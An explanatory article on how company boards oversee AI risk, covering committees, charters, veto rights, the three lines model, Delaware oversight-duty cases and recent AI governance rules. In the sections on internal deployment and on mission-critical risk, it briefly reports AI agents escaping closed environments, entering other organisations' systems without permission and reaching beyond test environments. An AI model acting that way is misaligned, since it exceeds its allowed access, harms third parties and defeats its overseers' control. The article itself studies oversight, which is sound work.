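# Board oversight of AI risk: committees, charters and vetoes over deployment

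## How boards, committees and executives divide authority over AI

Board oversight of AI risk is the part of corporate governance that determines who in a company is accountable for the harm its AI systems could do, and who may stop a system from going into use. It concerns the few companies that train powerful models and the many that buy them. It involves the board of directors, committees of its members, the chief executive and, in some companies, an AI risk officer. Here, "AI risk officer" means the senior executive responsible for AI risk, whose title may be chief risk officer, head of preparedness or responsible scaling officer.

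### What a board does, and what it leaves to management

A board of directors is a small group at the top of a company, usually elected by the shareholders. Mondaq's *The Board Director's Playbook* notes that the statute in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, puts a company's business and affairs under the board's direction. In practice, most directors of a large company work part-time, meet every month or two, and delegate the running of the business to executives.

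The powers that boards keep for themselves are fairly standard across countries. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose governance principles many states use as a reference, expects a board to guide strategy, review budgets and major spending, and choose and, when necessary, replace the chief executive. The board also sets the company's risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amount of risk the company will accept to reach its goals, and oversees how management handles those risks. Directors have legal duties of care and loyalty in all of this work.

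Executives ordinarily hire staff, build products and pick launch dates, and the board may hear about a particular launch only afterwards. This is sensible for most products but awkward for a company that trains powerful AI, because releasing a new model may be the riskiest thing the company does all year, and the decision is left to the people who most want to release it.

An AI company's board could, for example, replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit ahead of safety, block a partnership with the military, or set up an ethics board (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). But replacing a chief executive is a drastic way to delay one launch, and all these measures depend on the directors knowing that something is wrong. Schuett points out that non-executive directors rely heavily on what the executives tell them, so the executives supply most of the information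 used to supervise them.

Much therefore depends on who the directors are. An independent director is not an employee and has no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. Some countries put independent directors on their own supervisory board, above a management board made up entirely of executives. US and UK companies normally have a single board. The chief executive often sits on it and, in some companies, also chairs it. The OECD regards separating the posts of chief executive and chair as good practice.

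### Committees, charters and decision rights

Full boards are too large and meet too rarely to examine any subject closely, so they delegate. A **board committee** is a group of directors that the board assigns to a defined subject. An audit committee, for example, reviews the accounts and questions the auditors before the full board sees the figures. Committees for risk, nominations and executive pay are also common. Under the OECD's principles, the board keeps final responsibility for overseeing the risk management system, even when a committee does the work.

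A **committee charter** is the board-approved document that sets out a committee's duties, membership and powers. It might, for instance, require a majority of independent directors and entitle the committee to see safety test results before every major release. A **role charter** does the same job for one executive, setting out a mandate, powers, reporting lines and protections. An AI risk officer's role charter might provide that the chief executive cannot dismiss the officer without the committee's consent. (American lawyers also use "charter" for the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document. That document outranks both of these.)

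**Ratification**, or formal approval by the board, turns a charter from a management policy into an act of the board. If a chief executive drafts the AI risk officer's role charter and the board votes to adopt it, the chief executive cannot later rewrite it alone. Anyone can write the draft. In Entrepreneur's *What Chairing the Space Force Association Taught Me About AI Governance*, a former chairman of the association describes drafting every committee's charter himself and putting the drafts before the board, because he thought a blank page paralyses people.

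**Decision rights** specify who may propose, advise on, approve, block or overturn a given decision. For example, a company might write that the head of product proposes a launch, the AI risk officer may block it, and only the safety committee may lift the block. A charter that gives an officer "responsibility for AI safety" without defining decision rights can leave it unclear what happens when that officer objects.

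The Entrepreneur piece argues that committees should set limits in advance and one named person should make the decisions within them, because consensus takes longer with every extra person in the room and nobody can be blamed for a shared decision. It is an opinion piece based on one man's experience, but Schuett similarly argues that when AI companies split ultimate responsibility for risk between executives, they tend to dilute it. Neither argument settles which person to name, and someone whose bonus depends on the launch will decide quickly and perhaps badly.

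### The three lines model

Banks and companies in many other industries usually address that problem with the three lines model, which groups the people who deal with risk by how far removed they are from taking it.

The first line consists of the teams that build and launch the product. They must look for, test for and reduce the risks they create. In an AI company, Schuett places research leads and product managers in this line and assigns final responsibility to the executive who heads research or product, such as the chief technology officer.

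The second line is the risk function. It gives the people building AI systems expertise they lack, and monitors and challenges them. Lawyers and compliance staff belong to it when they advise, but Schuett would move them to the first line if they have the power to decide. The AI risk officer, the one person accountable for the risk management process, is usually part of the second line too.

The third line is internal audit, whose employees work independently of management and check the other two lines. In one of Schuett's examples, they might look for ways researchers could get around a policy that requires them to assess a model's effects on society. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the same model to providers of AI services, with the development department as the first line, the risk management department as the second and internal audit as the third.

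The board delegates the running of the company to management, which includes both the teams that build AI and the risk function, and it oversees internal audit directly. It should receive information by more than one route, so that if the chief executive softens the risk function's report, the directors can still rely on internal audit, which the chief executive does not manage. Schuett has the AI risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, while internal audit reports to the audit committee.

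The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the best-known version of the three lines model. Its 2020 edition dropped the older name, "three lines of defence". The IIA's *Statements of Position* dates the latest edition to 8 July 2026 and gives the board as its primary audience. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by a risk management software company, finds the new text not materially different from the old.

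It is unclear how well the three lines of defence model works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence was research on internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey did not measure whether risk actually fell.

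The criticisms Schuett collects are more specific than the praise. Builders have an incentive to prefer profit when it conflicts with safety. Risk staff can come to share the outlook of the people they supervise, or lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Extra layers may also create false comfort, and Schuett quotes two earlier writers who warn that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He thinks the model survives these objections if a company implements it well. That is plausible, but it means the model's success depends mostly on the implementation.

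The model's more important limitation is that a company can adopt all three lines faithfully and still have nobody below the chief executive with the authority to block a launch. The risk function advises, monitors and challenges. Protecht says the first line makes decisions and the second improves their quality. Internal audit is even further from the decision. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes its work as assurance and advice without decision-making authority, and an auditor who could block launches would end up auditing their own blocks. A veto for the AI risk officer is an addition to the model that the board has to make deliberately.

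The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, has four layers, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They are internal controls on models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the others and receives their reports. This resembles the three lines with a board on top, except that an outside auditor replaces internal audit. Schuett regards outside audits as a complement to internal ones, not a substitute, because outsiders may lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive research, and an audit captures a single moment. The committee is also responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems found, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord has a similar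 gap, since the four commitments Crowell & Moring describes do not include a power to halt a release.

### The decisions that can carry a stop

"Stopping an AI system" can mean several things, and an officer with the power to do one of them may not have the power to do the others. A company could give someone the right to say no at four points.

Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model. Blocking a training run before it starts prevents the model's risks from arising, but whoever blocks it has less evidence than they would have later, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. They must argue from earlier models and forecasts.

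*Internal deployment.* Companies often put an AI system into use among their own staff, on their own computers, well before any customer gets access. This stage needs its own approval gate because a model can do damage outside the company before it is on sale. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) notes that AI agents have recently escaped their closed environments and targeted other organisations' systems.

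*External release* is what most people have in mind when they talk about a veto. Release can be partial. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026. A power to block release is therefore more useful if it also covers which customers get access, what safeguards apply and who approves each expansion.

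*Withdrawing a released system.* After a launch, unlike before it, delay leaves the system in use, and customers may have built their own work around it. A right to block launches does not automatically include a right to withdraw a system, so if a charter doesn't mention withdrawal, the decision probably stays with the chief executive. If anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), withdrawing it may be impossible.

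### Companies that build frontier models and companies that buy AI tools

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, each face all four decisions. A&O Shearman describes most other businesses as sitting between AI suppliers upstream and their own customers downstream. A retailer that buys a customer-service assistant decides whether to let staff use it, whether to offer it to customers and when to switch it off, but has no training run to stop. Its supplier may also change the underlying model without asking. The boundary between the two groups is somewhat blurred, since the firm expects almost every business to adapt models or build applications on them.

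The board of a company that buys AI faces less risk from any single system but has many more systems to track. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026), guidance for UK directors, advises the board to keep the ultimate decision over AI implementation, including veto powers. A&O Shearman describes an "explosion" of uses across organisations as AI platforms spread among staff. No board can rule on each use, so the firm tells directors to concentrate on the commercially significant and higher-risk ones. Management decides the rest within any limits the board has set.

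A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so its board could vote on each one. But the board would be voting on technical evidence that its own executives had selected, often with a launch date they had already chosen. This is why there is interest in giving a committee, or an AI risk officer who works with the evidence every day, some power to stop a release before the question reaches the full board.

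Developers and buyers of AI need to know whether the full board, one of its committees or an executive is responsible for AI risk. They also need to know what that body is allowed to do beyond reading reports and asking questions, and whether its powers can include a binding veto, meaning a block on deployment that the chief executive cannot overturn alone.

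## The legal duty of directors to oversee AI risk

Delaware judges can hold directors personally liable for failing to oversee their company, but they rarely do. They developed this duty of oversight over about thirty years, in lawsuits over payments to doctors, money laundering, contaminated ice cream and aircraft crashes. None of those cases concerned AI, so applying the duty to an AI developer requires an argument by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close.

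The cases are derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must either ask it to bring the claim or show that asking would be pointless, for instance because most directors would face a serious risk of liability themselves. The two sides usually argue over this question before any trial, and the judge decides it based on the facts the shareholder alleges.

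### Caremark and the two ways to breach the duty

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees. Federal law barred it from paying doctors to refer patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Caremark paid doctors for consulting and research, some of whom also sent it patients. Prosecutors indicted the company in 1994, alleging among other things that it had paid one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. Caremark eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

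In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor Allen only had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, but he also narrowed an older rule. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court had said that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" when they had no reason to suspect wrongdoing. Allen thought directors must at least try, in good faith, to ensure that the company has an adequate system for getting information to them, though its level of detail was a matter for their business judgement. He would find a lack of good faith only in "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and he called a claim of this kind possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. He thought the high bar probably helped shareholders too, because it made capable people more willing to serve as directors.

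The Caremark directors easily met the standard. Lawyers regularly updated the company's guide to contracts with doctors, the outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls, and staff had a confidential hotline for reporting illegal conduct. Allen approved the settlement, which contained little beyond promises of closer supervision and a new compliance committee.

He also distinguished a failure to pay attention from a bad decision. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not hold directors liable for a wrong decision if they considered the question in good faith and by a rational process, even if the judge thinks the decision was stupid. The rule therefore gives strong protection to directors who read a model's safety results, argue about them and approve a release that ends in disaster. Directors who never asked for the results are more exposed, at least in principle.

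The Delaware Supreme Court made Allen's test settled law ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Two men running a Ponzi scheme had used accounts at AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, and the bank's staff had failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The shareholders lost their suit against the directors, even though a federal regulator had found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate board oversight.

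The court described two ways for directors to breach the duty:

- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up, then consciously fail to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from news of problems.

Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and most claims fail on this point. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is a terrible result, since the court refused to equate "a bad outcome with bad faith". AmSouth's directors were also helped by records showing that the officer in charge of money-laundering compliance had briefed the board every year for five years, that a board committee reviewed the programme each quarter, and that the board had adopted an updated written policy four months before it learned of the criminal investigation. The shareholders conceded that no warnings had reached the directors.

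Oversight claims rarely succeed, but those that do can make directors pay damages. This is because the claims require proof of a knowing failure. AmSouth's certificate of incorporation, like those of many Delaware companies, had a clause protecting directors from paying damages for carelessness. The court classed a knowing failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty, which no such clause can cover.

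### Ice cream, aircraft and "mission critical" risk

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In early 2015 an outbreak of the bacterium listeria killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workers. Managers had received warnings for years. In 2009 inspectors found condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

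The board's minutes from 2014 contain no discussion of listeria. The only mention of sanitation came in September, when an executive told the directors that an outside audit had gone well. They first discussed the contamination two days after the first recall, and left the response to management. A month later they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and staff.

The trial judge dismissed the shareholder's suit, reasoning that Blue Bell did monitor food safety and that the shareholder was really complaining about how badly the monitoring worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The complaint alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, the directors set aside no regular time for it, and nobody required managers to bring them safety reports. Managers told the board about general operations and chose whether to include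 food safety. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the court thought the Caremark duty would be "a chimera" if such an arrangement satisfied it where compliance is "essential and mission critical".

That phrase has shaped the law since. The shareholder must still show bad faith, but the phrase makes bad faith easier to infer. If a risk could destroy the company and the directors never arranged to hear about it, a judge may conclude that the omission was deliberate.

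Boeing's directors had the same problem on a larger scale. Shareholders sued after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) let most of the case against the directors proceed. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, reports that Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn accepted the allegations on both kinds of breach, namely that the board had set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and that it had ignored warning signs between the two crashes. These signs included press reports about the crashes, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) notes. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

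Written records mattered a great deal in the Boeing case. Delaware law lets shareholders demand a company's books and records before they sue, and the judge thought it reasonable to assume that any evidence helpful to the directors but missing from those records did not exist, according to the law firm Weil (2021). Informal talks with the chief executive about safety, however frequent, would not help a director if the minutes did not record them.

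The case settled for $237.5 million, a sum JD Supra called "staggering", before any court decided whether the directors had breached their duty. Still, a claim that survives the first stage gives shareholders considerable bargaining power. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, placed the decision in a series of product-safety cases that left independent directors facing possible personal liability.

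In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers. McDonald's shareholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight as directors do, though usually only for their own part of the business, and that they must report serious warnings upwards. That March he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once they learned of the problem. An AI risk officer who knowingly fails to report an alarming test result could therefore be personally liable, and so could a chief executive, whose duty covers the whole company.

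### When AI safety is mission critical

A company that sells little besides AI models looks a lot like Blue Bell, because its customers must be able to trust the product and one bad failure could end the business. A larger company such as Google has other sources of income, but so did Boeing, and the judge in its case still treated aircraft safety as mission critical. A furniture shop with a customer-service chatbot, by contrast, could lose the chatbot and carry on. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans falls between these cases, and whether that AI is mission critical would depend on how much harm an error could do and how quickly anyone would notice.

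The largest developers have now had warnings about their models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Any similar incident now reported to a board is a warning sign of the kind AmSouth's directors never received.

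The analogy has weaknesses, however, because the Caremark line of cases developed around companies that broke the law. Allen wrote about losses from failing to meet legal standards, and federal rules required Blue Bell to keep a written food safety plan. Far fewer rules apply to frontier AI, so directors could argue that releasing a risky but lawful model is an ordinary business risk, which the business judgment rule protects. I think that argument is weaker when a model hacks into someone else's computers, since that may be illegal whether a person or a model does it. It also gets weaker each time a legislature turns a voluntary safety practice into a legal requirement.

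 The gap between "risky" and "unlawful" is narrower for AI than it was a few years ago, but it has not closed.

The other weakness is that the claim belongs to the company, so it covers only the company's losses. The judges in Marchand remarked that the shareholders' losses mattered less than the three deaths, but the suit was about the losses. If a model badly harms strangers and its developer pays nothing, shareholders have little to recover. The suits also come late. Shareholders of Caremark, Blue Bell and Boeing all sued after the damage, when it was too late to stop a product from going on sale.

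Directors who want to be able to show good faith can work backwards from what AmSouth had and Blue Bell lacked. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) advises boards to match their committee charters and regular reports to the risks inherent in the business. At an AI developer, the useful records would include:

- a committee charter that names model safety, and a calendar with fixed time for it;
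- a written rule that management must send the board certain items, such as dangerous-capability test results and security breaches, whether or not management thinks them important;
- minutes of what the directors asked, including when the AI risk officer objected to a launch;
- evidence that somebody fixed each problem, or the board's reasons for accepting it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses keeping such records in a form the company can give to shareholders. But a board could keep excellent records while safety remains poor. AmSouth had a nineteen-person compliance department and a committee for suspicious activity but still missed the Ponzi scheme.

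These cases do not require a board to give anyone a veto. A later section considers whether it may lawfully do so. The cases do give directors a self-interested reason to want disputed launches on their agenda. If the AI risk officer objects to a launch and the board discusses the objection and sides with the chief executive, the business judgment rule protects that decision. If the directors receive the objection and ignore it, they are close to the second kind of breach. A rule that sends every unresolved objection to the board would help protect the directors even if they overruled the officer every time.

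### What newer rules ask of boards and senior officers

Rules written for AI developers are more specific about governance than the Delaware cases are. The most detailed is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, and signatories must divide responsibility for their risks. A board committee or a suitable independent body can oversee the risks. Executives who run the core business, such as the head of research or product, are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run the core business. Internal audit or an outside assessor checks that the arrangements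 work. This resembles the three lines model, with a board committee on top. Signatories also commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment can stop a model, but the company itself judges the risks, and the chapter does not require it to give any one officer a veto.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains less about boards. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The Act covers extensive internal use as well as release to customers. Its most useful provision for directors is a whistleblower rule. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors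 at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it. Blue Bell's board had no comparable system. SB 53 does not require a board safety committee or a board veto over deployment.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois has added safety audits with its bill, SB 315, that California adopted new laws in October 2026 to validate AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act covering risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

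These rules may matter most in oversight suits. A developer that breaks its reporting duties under a state law has broken the law in the ordinary sense, so its directors lose one of their better defences.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 deals with boards more directly than any of the state laws. Its four layers (see the previous section) range from internal controls to an independent board committee. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

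Six executives signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, its president, for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. An executive's signature is not board ratification, so each board still has to adopt the commitment.

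The accord is unenforceable and creates no legal duty, although President Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Business Standard reports, "almost like a constitution". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law over time. A shareholder might still use the accord in a Delaware court as evidence that the company's leaders knew how serious the risks were.

The sharpest criticism of the accord is that it does not say who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then certify them, or accept so narrow a scope that the main risks fall outside it. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from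 stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. The nearest thing to an answer is the signatories' promise to meet regularly and agree on standards.

Her objection is about outside assessors, but the board committee raises the same question, and Delaware judges already have a way of answering it. In Marchand, the shareholder had to show that a majority of Blue Bell's directors could not judge fairly whether to sue the chief executive, and was one director short until the court counted W.J. Rankin, who had retired as finance chief in 2014. The court doubted his impartiality because he owed his whole career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. An AI company would find a test like that harder to satisfy than a promise to appoint people who are not on the payroll, particularly when the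 founder has chosen most of the board.

Developers that agree on standards together also take on antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed suits accusing developers of coordinating to "pace" AI development, and that the signatories' regular meetings could lead to more. A board that independently decides to hold back its own company's model should not face this risk.

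## Which board committee takes AI risk, and how it is built

Blue Bell's directors had no committee that dealt with food safety, and this counted heavily against them in court. When a board wants to avoid the same mistake with AI, oversight usually goes to the full board, the audit committee, a risk committee, a technology committee, or a new committee that deals only with safety. Companies describe the choice in their committee charters and in their proxy statements, the documents that listed US companies send to shareholders before each annual meeting.

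### Five homes for AI risk

Keeping AI with the full board suits a company where AI affects most of the business. Every director hears the same evidence, and none can later say that overseeing AI was a committee's job. The drawback is that full boards have limited meeting time. Only about a quarter of directors discuss AI at every board meeting, according to Protiviti's global survey *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*.

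At Lockheed Martin, the US arms maker, the full board oversees AI, but committees handle parts of the work. Wenger (2026) examined the company's 2025 proxy statement in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, written for Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The audit committee hears about AI in finance and accounting, another committee reviews AI in classified programmes, and the governance committee oversees a plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles. A risk that fits none of these, such as a fault in an unclassified autonomous system, presumably goes to the full board, which already has a crowded agenda.

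Boards that assign AI risk to a committee most often choose the audit committee. It already exists, and US rules require every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. Its members also have long experience questioning management's figures.

Audit committees are busy, however, and may overemphasise the risks of technology, according to Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026). At a company that trains powerful models, that emphasis on risk might be welcome. A bigger problem is that auditing skills help a director check that a safety test took place and that someone signed the result, but are much less help in judging whether the test was hard enough to reveal that a model could help someone make a virus.

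Many audit committee members seem to know this. Of the nearly 250 chairs and members who responded to Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality for Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report*, 82% described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026), 57% of surveyed accountants who lead outside audits put AI governance among the biggest challenges for audit committees, ahead of cybersecurity at 51%. Lockheed's audit committee has a more manageable task because it oversees AI mainly where it affects the accounts.

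A risk committee can weigh AI against the company's other risks and the board's risk appetite. Banks have the most experience with risk committees. Federal Reserve rules require large US banks to have one that meets at least quarterly, and the chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Risk committees are weaker on dangers without a history of losses. Directors who have spent years estimating loan losses may not know how to handle a risk that nobody can price, and AI may become just one of many risks on the committee's list.

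Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee is a risk committee with a narrower remit. Meta's proxy statement assigns it "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures", as well as content governance and the well-being of young users. The explicit mention of AI development is unusual, but those other subjects cause Meta trouble every week, which leaves the committee less time to consider a dangerous model.

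Directors on a technology committee are more likely to understand a test report. Their committee often handles technology strategy too, so it may be overseeing the risks of a system it urged the company to adopt. Citigroup's Technology Committee, for example, reviews AI among the trends that could affect the bank's strategy, and also reviews information from management about the bank's policies and standards for generative AI. Wenger found that Citigroup's 2025 proxy statement identified no director with AI-specific expertise, though the bank trains directors on the subject, so even a technology committee may still depend on managers for its technical understanding.

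A dedicated safety committee has time for AI risk, and it gives an AI risk officer an obvious place to raise objections. Boeing's board created one for aerospace safety in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. The best-known example in AI is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which a later section examines. This type suits companies whose main product is also their main source of danger, but at a retailer it would soon have too little to discuss. The risk is that the committee becomes isolated. Other directors may treat safety as settled once the committee has reviewed it, while the pay committee keeps rewarding executives for hitting launch dates.

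### What large companies have chosen

*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, reports that most S&P 500 companies have widened an existing committee's remit, usually the audit committee's, to cover technology matters such as AI. The share of S&P 500 boards with a technology committee has risen slowly, from 10% in 2018 to 17% in 2026.

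The shift towards technology committees is more certain than its size. EY's review from a year earlier put technology committees at 13% in 2025 (summarised in Morrison, 2025, *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways*), but the newer series has them at 15% in 2022. EY may have changed its data source or its definition. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the Conference Board, a nonprofit business research group, also sees a shift towards technology committees since 2023, although audit committees still lead.

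Several organisations have counted how many companies tell shareholders who oversees AI, but their samples differ. Niemann (2025) reports EY's count for the Fortune 100 in *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures*, and EY's own *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) limits the sample to the 80 companies that had filed by 31 July 2025. Wenger covers the S&P 100, and ISS-Corporate (2026) covers the S&P 500. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has the widest US sample. Glass Lewis's *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI* (2026) covers Europe, and Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* covers a worldwide sample compiled by the AI Company Data Initiative.

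| Count | Companies | Date of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemann (EY) | 80 of the Fortune 100 | Filings to July 2025 | 40% give AI to at least one committee, up from 11% in 2024 |
| Wenger (Glass Lewis) | S&P 100 | 2025 proxy statements | 54% disclose board oversight; about 34% name a committee, 20% the full board |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2025 | 22% disclose board oversight |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | 8% disclose board oversight |
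| *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI* (Glass Lewis) | Large European companies | 2026 | About 70% have board oversight |
| Portfolio Adviser (AI Company Data Initiative) | Almost 3,000 companies worldwide | 2025 | 40% report oversight by the board or a committee |

Company size explains some of the spread, since the biggest companies disclose most. Definitions probably explain much of the rest, because analysts might disagree about whether a sentence saying that the board "considers technology risks including AI" counts as oversight. The number has grown quickly whichever count is used. Mondaq's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025. Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup* (2025) reports from the same EY study that 21% of all Fortune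 100 companies chose the audit committee, which suggests that about half of those that named a committee did so.

These counts measure disclosure rather than oversight. Disclosure is mostly voluntary, and adding a sentence to a proxy statement takes little effort. The share of Fortune 100 companies that mention AI in describing directors' qualifications rose from 26% to 44% in a year, but Niemann notes that most companies that updated directors' biographies did so for sitting directors. Probably only some of these directors had learned something new, while the rest had reworded descriptions of their past work.

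Nondisclosure is also hard to interpret, because a board can question managers about AI every month without telling shareholders. Still, one survey suggests that many boards that disclosed nothing had not assigned AI oversight to anyone. The survey, in *Board Practices Quarterly* (2025), drew 60 responses in early 2025 to a question about where AI oversight lay, and the most common answer was that neither the board nor any committee expressly had it.

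The counts have a more basic fault for frontier AI, because they mostly concern a different risk. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 69% of around 600 directors of listed US companies chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property among the AI risks that most concerned them. The next most common worry was heavy spending without clear returns. A committee that oversees "AI risk" at a typical large company is therefore likely to be asking about leaked customer data, and having one is weak evidence that a board could handle a model that breaks into other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic filed no proxy statements in 2025, so counts based on those documents exclude them.

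### What researchers proposed for AI developers

Researchers were studying board oversight of AI risk at frontier developers before most companies mentioned AI to shareholders. Jonas Schuett published a paper on the three lines model in 2022. The next year, he and several co-authors presented a long list of proposals to other specialists.

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) should do. On average they agreed with every statement, including those calling for a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. The most popular practices were about testing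 and safeguards. For example, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models.

The survey is a useful record of what specialists would accept in 2023, but it is weak evidence that a risk committee reduces risk. The researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents did not have to choose between practices. It is also easy to agree that a company should have a risk committee when the statement leaves out who sits on it and what happens if the chief executive ignores the committee.

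*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a group that a company sets up to reduce the risks of its AI, whose members need not be directors. The paper divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. In 2019, Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees and others objected to some of the members. An outside group can include people who would never join a corporate board, but they do not have a director's legal powers or duties unless the company gives them something similar in a contract or in its founding documents.

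Schuett returned to internal audit in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), where he suggested that the auditors could also act as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on its staff's ability to recognise bad practices.

Regulators and companies have since adopted much of this structure in the EU's code of practice and the White House Accord. The newer surveys provide evidence that boards generally lack people able to do the work, a problem the 2023 papers could discuss only in principle.

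### Building the committee

A committee normally has three to five directors, and US stock exchanges set a minimum of three for audit committees. A committee of three can meet at short notice, which matters if a launch is days away. But if one member is travelling and another has a conflict of interest, a single director is left to decide. A committee of five can better handle absences and conflicts, but on a small board it could include half the directors.

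Expertise and independence tend to conflict in this field. Niemann's examples of newly appointed directors with AI backgrounds include the chief executive of an AI company and a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI businesses. Such directors can understand a safety report, but they may also hold shares in rivals, suppliers or customers of the company they oversee. They could still pass the usual independence test, which covers ties to the company itself. A charter can require committee members to declare holdings across the industry and to step aside from decisions where those holdings create a conflict.

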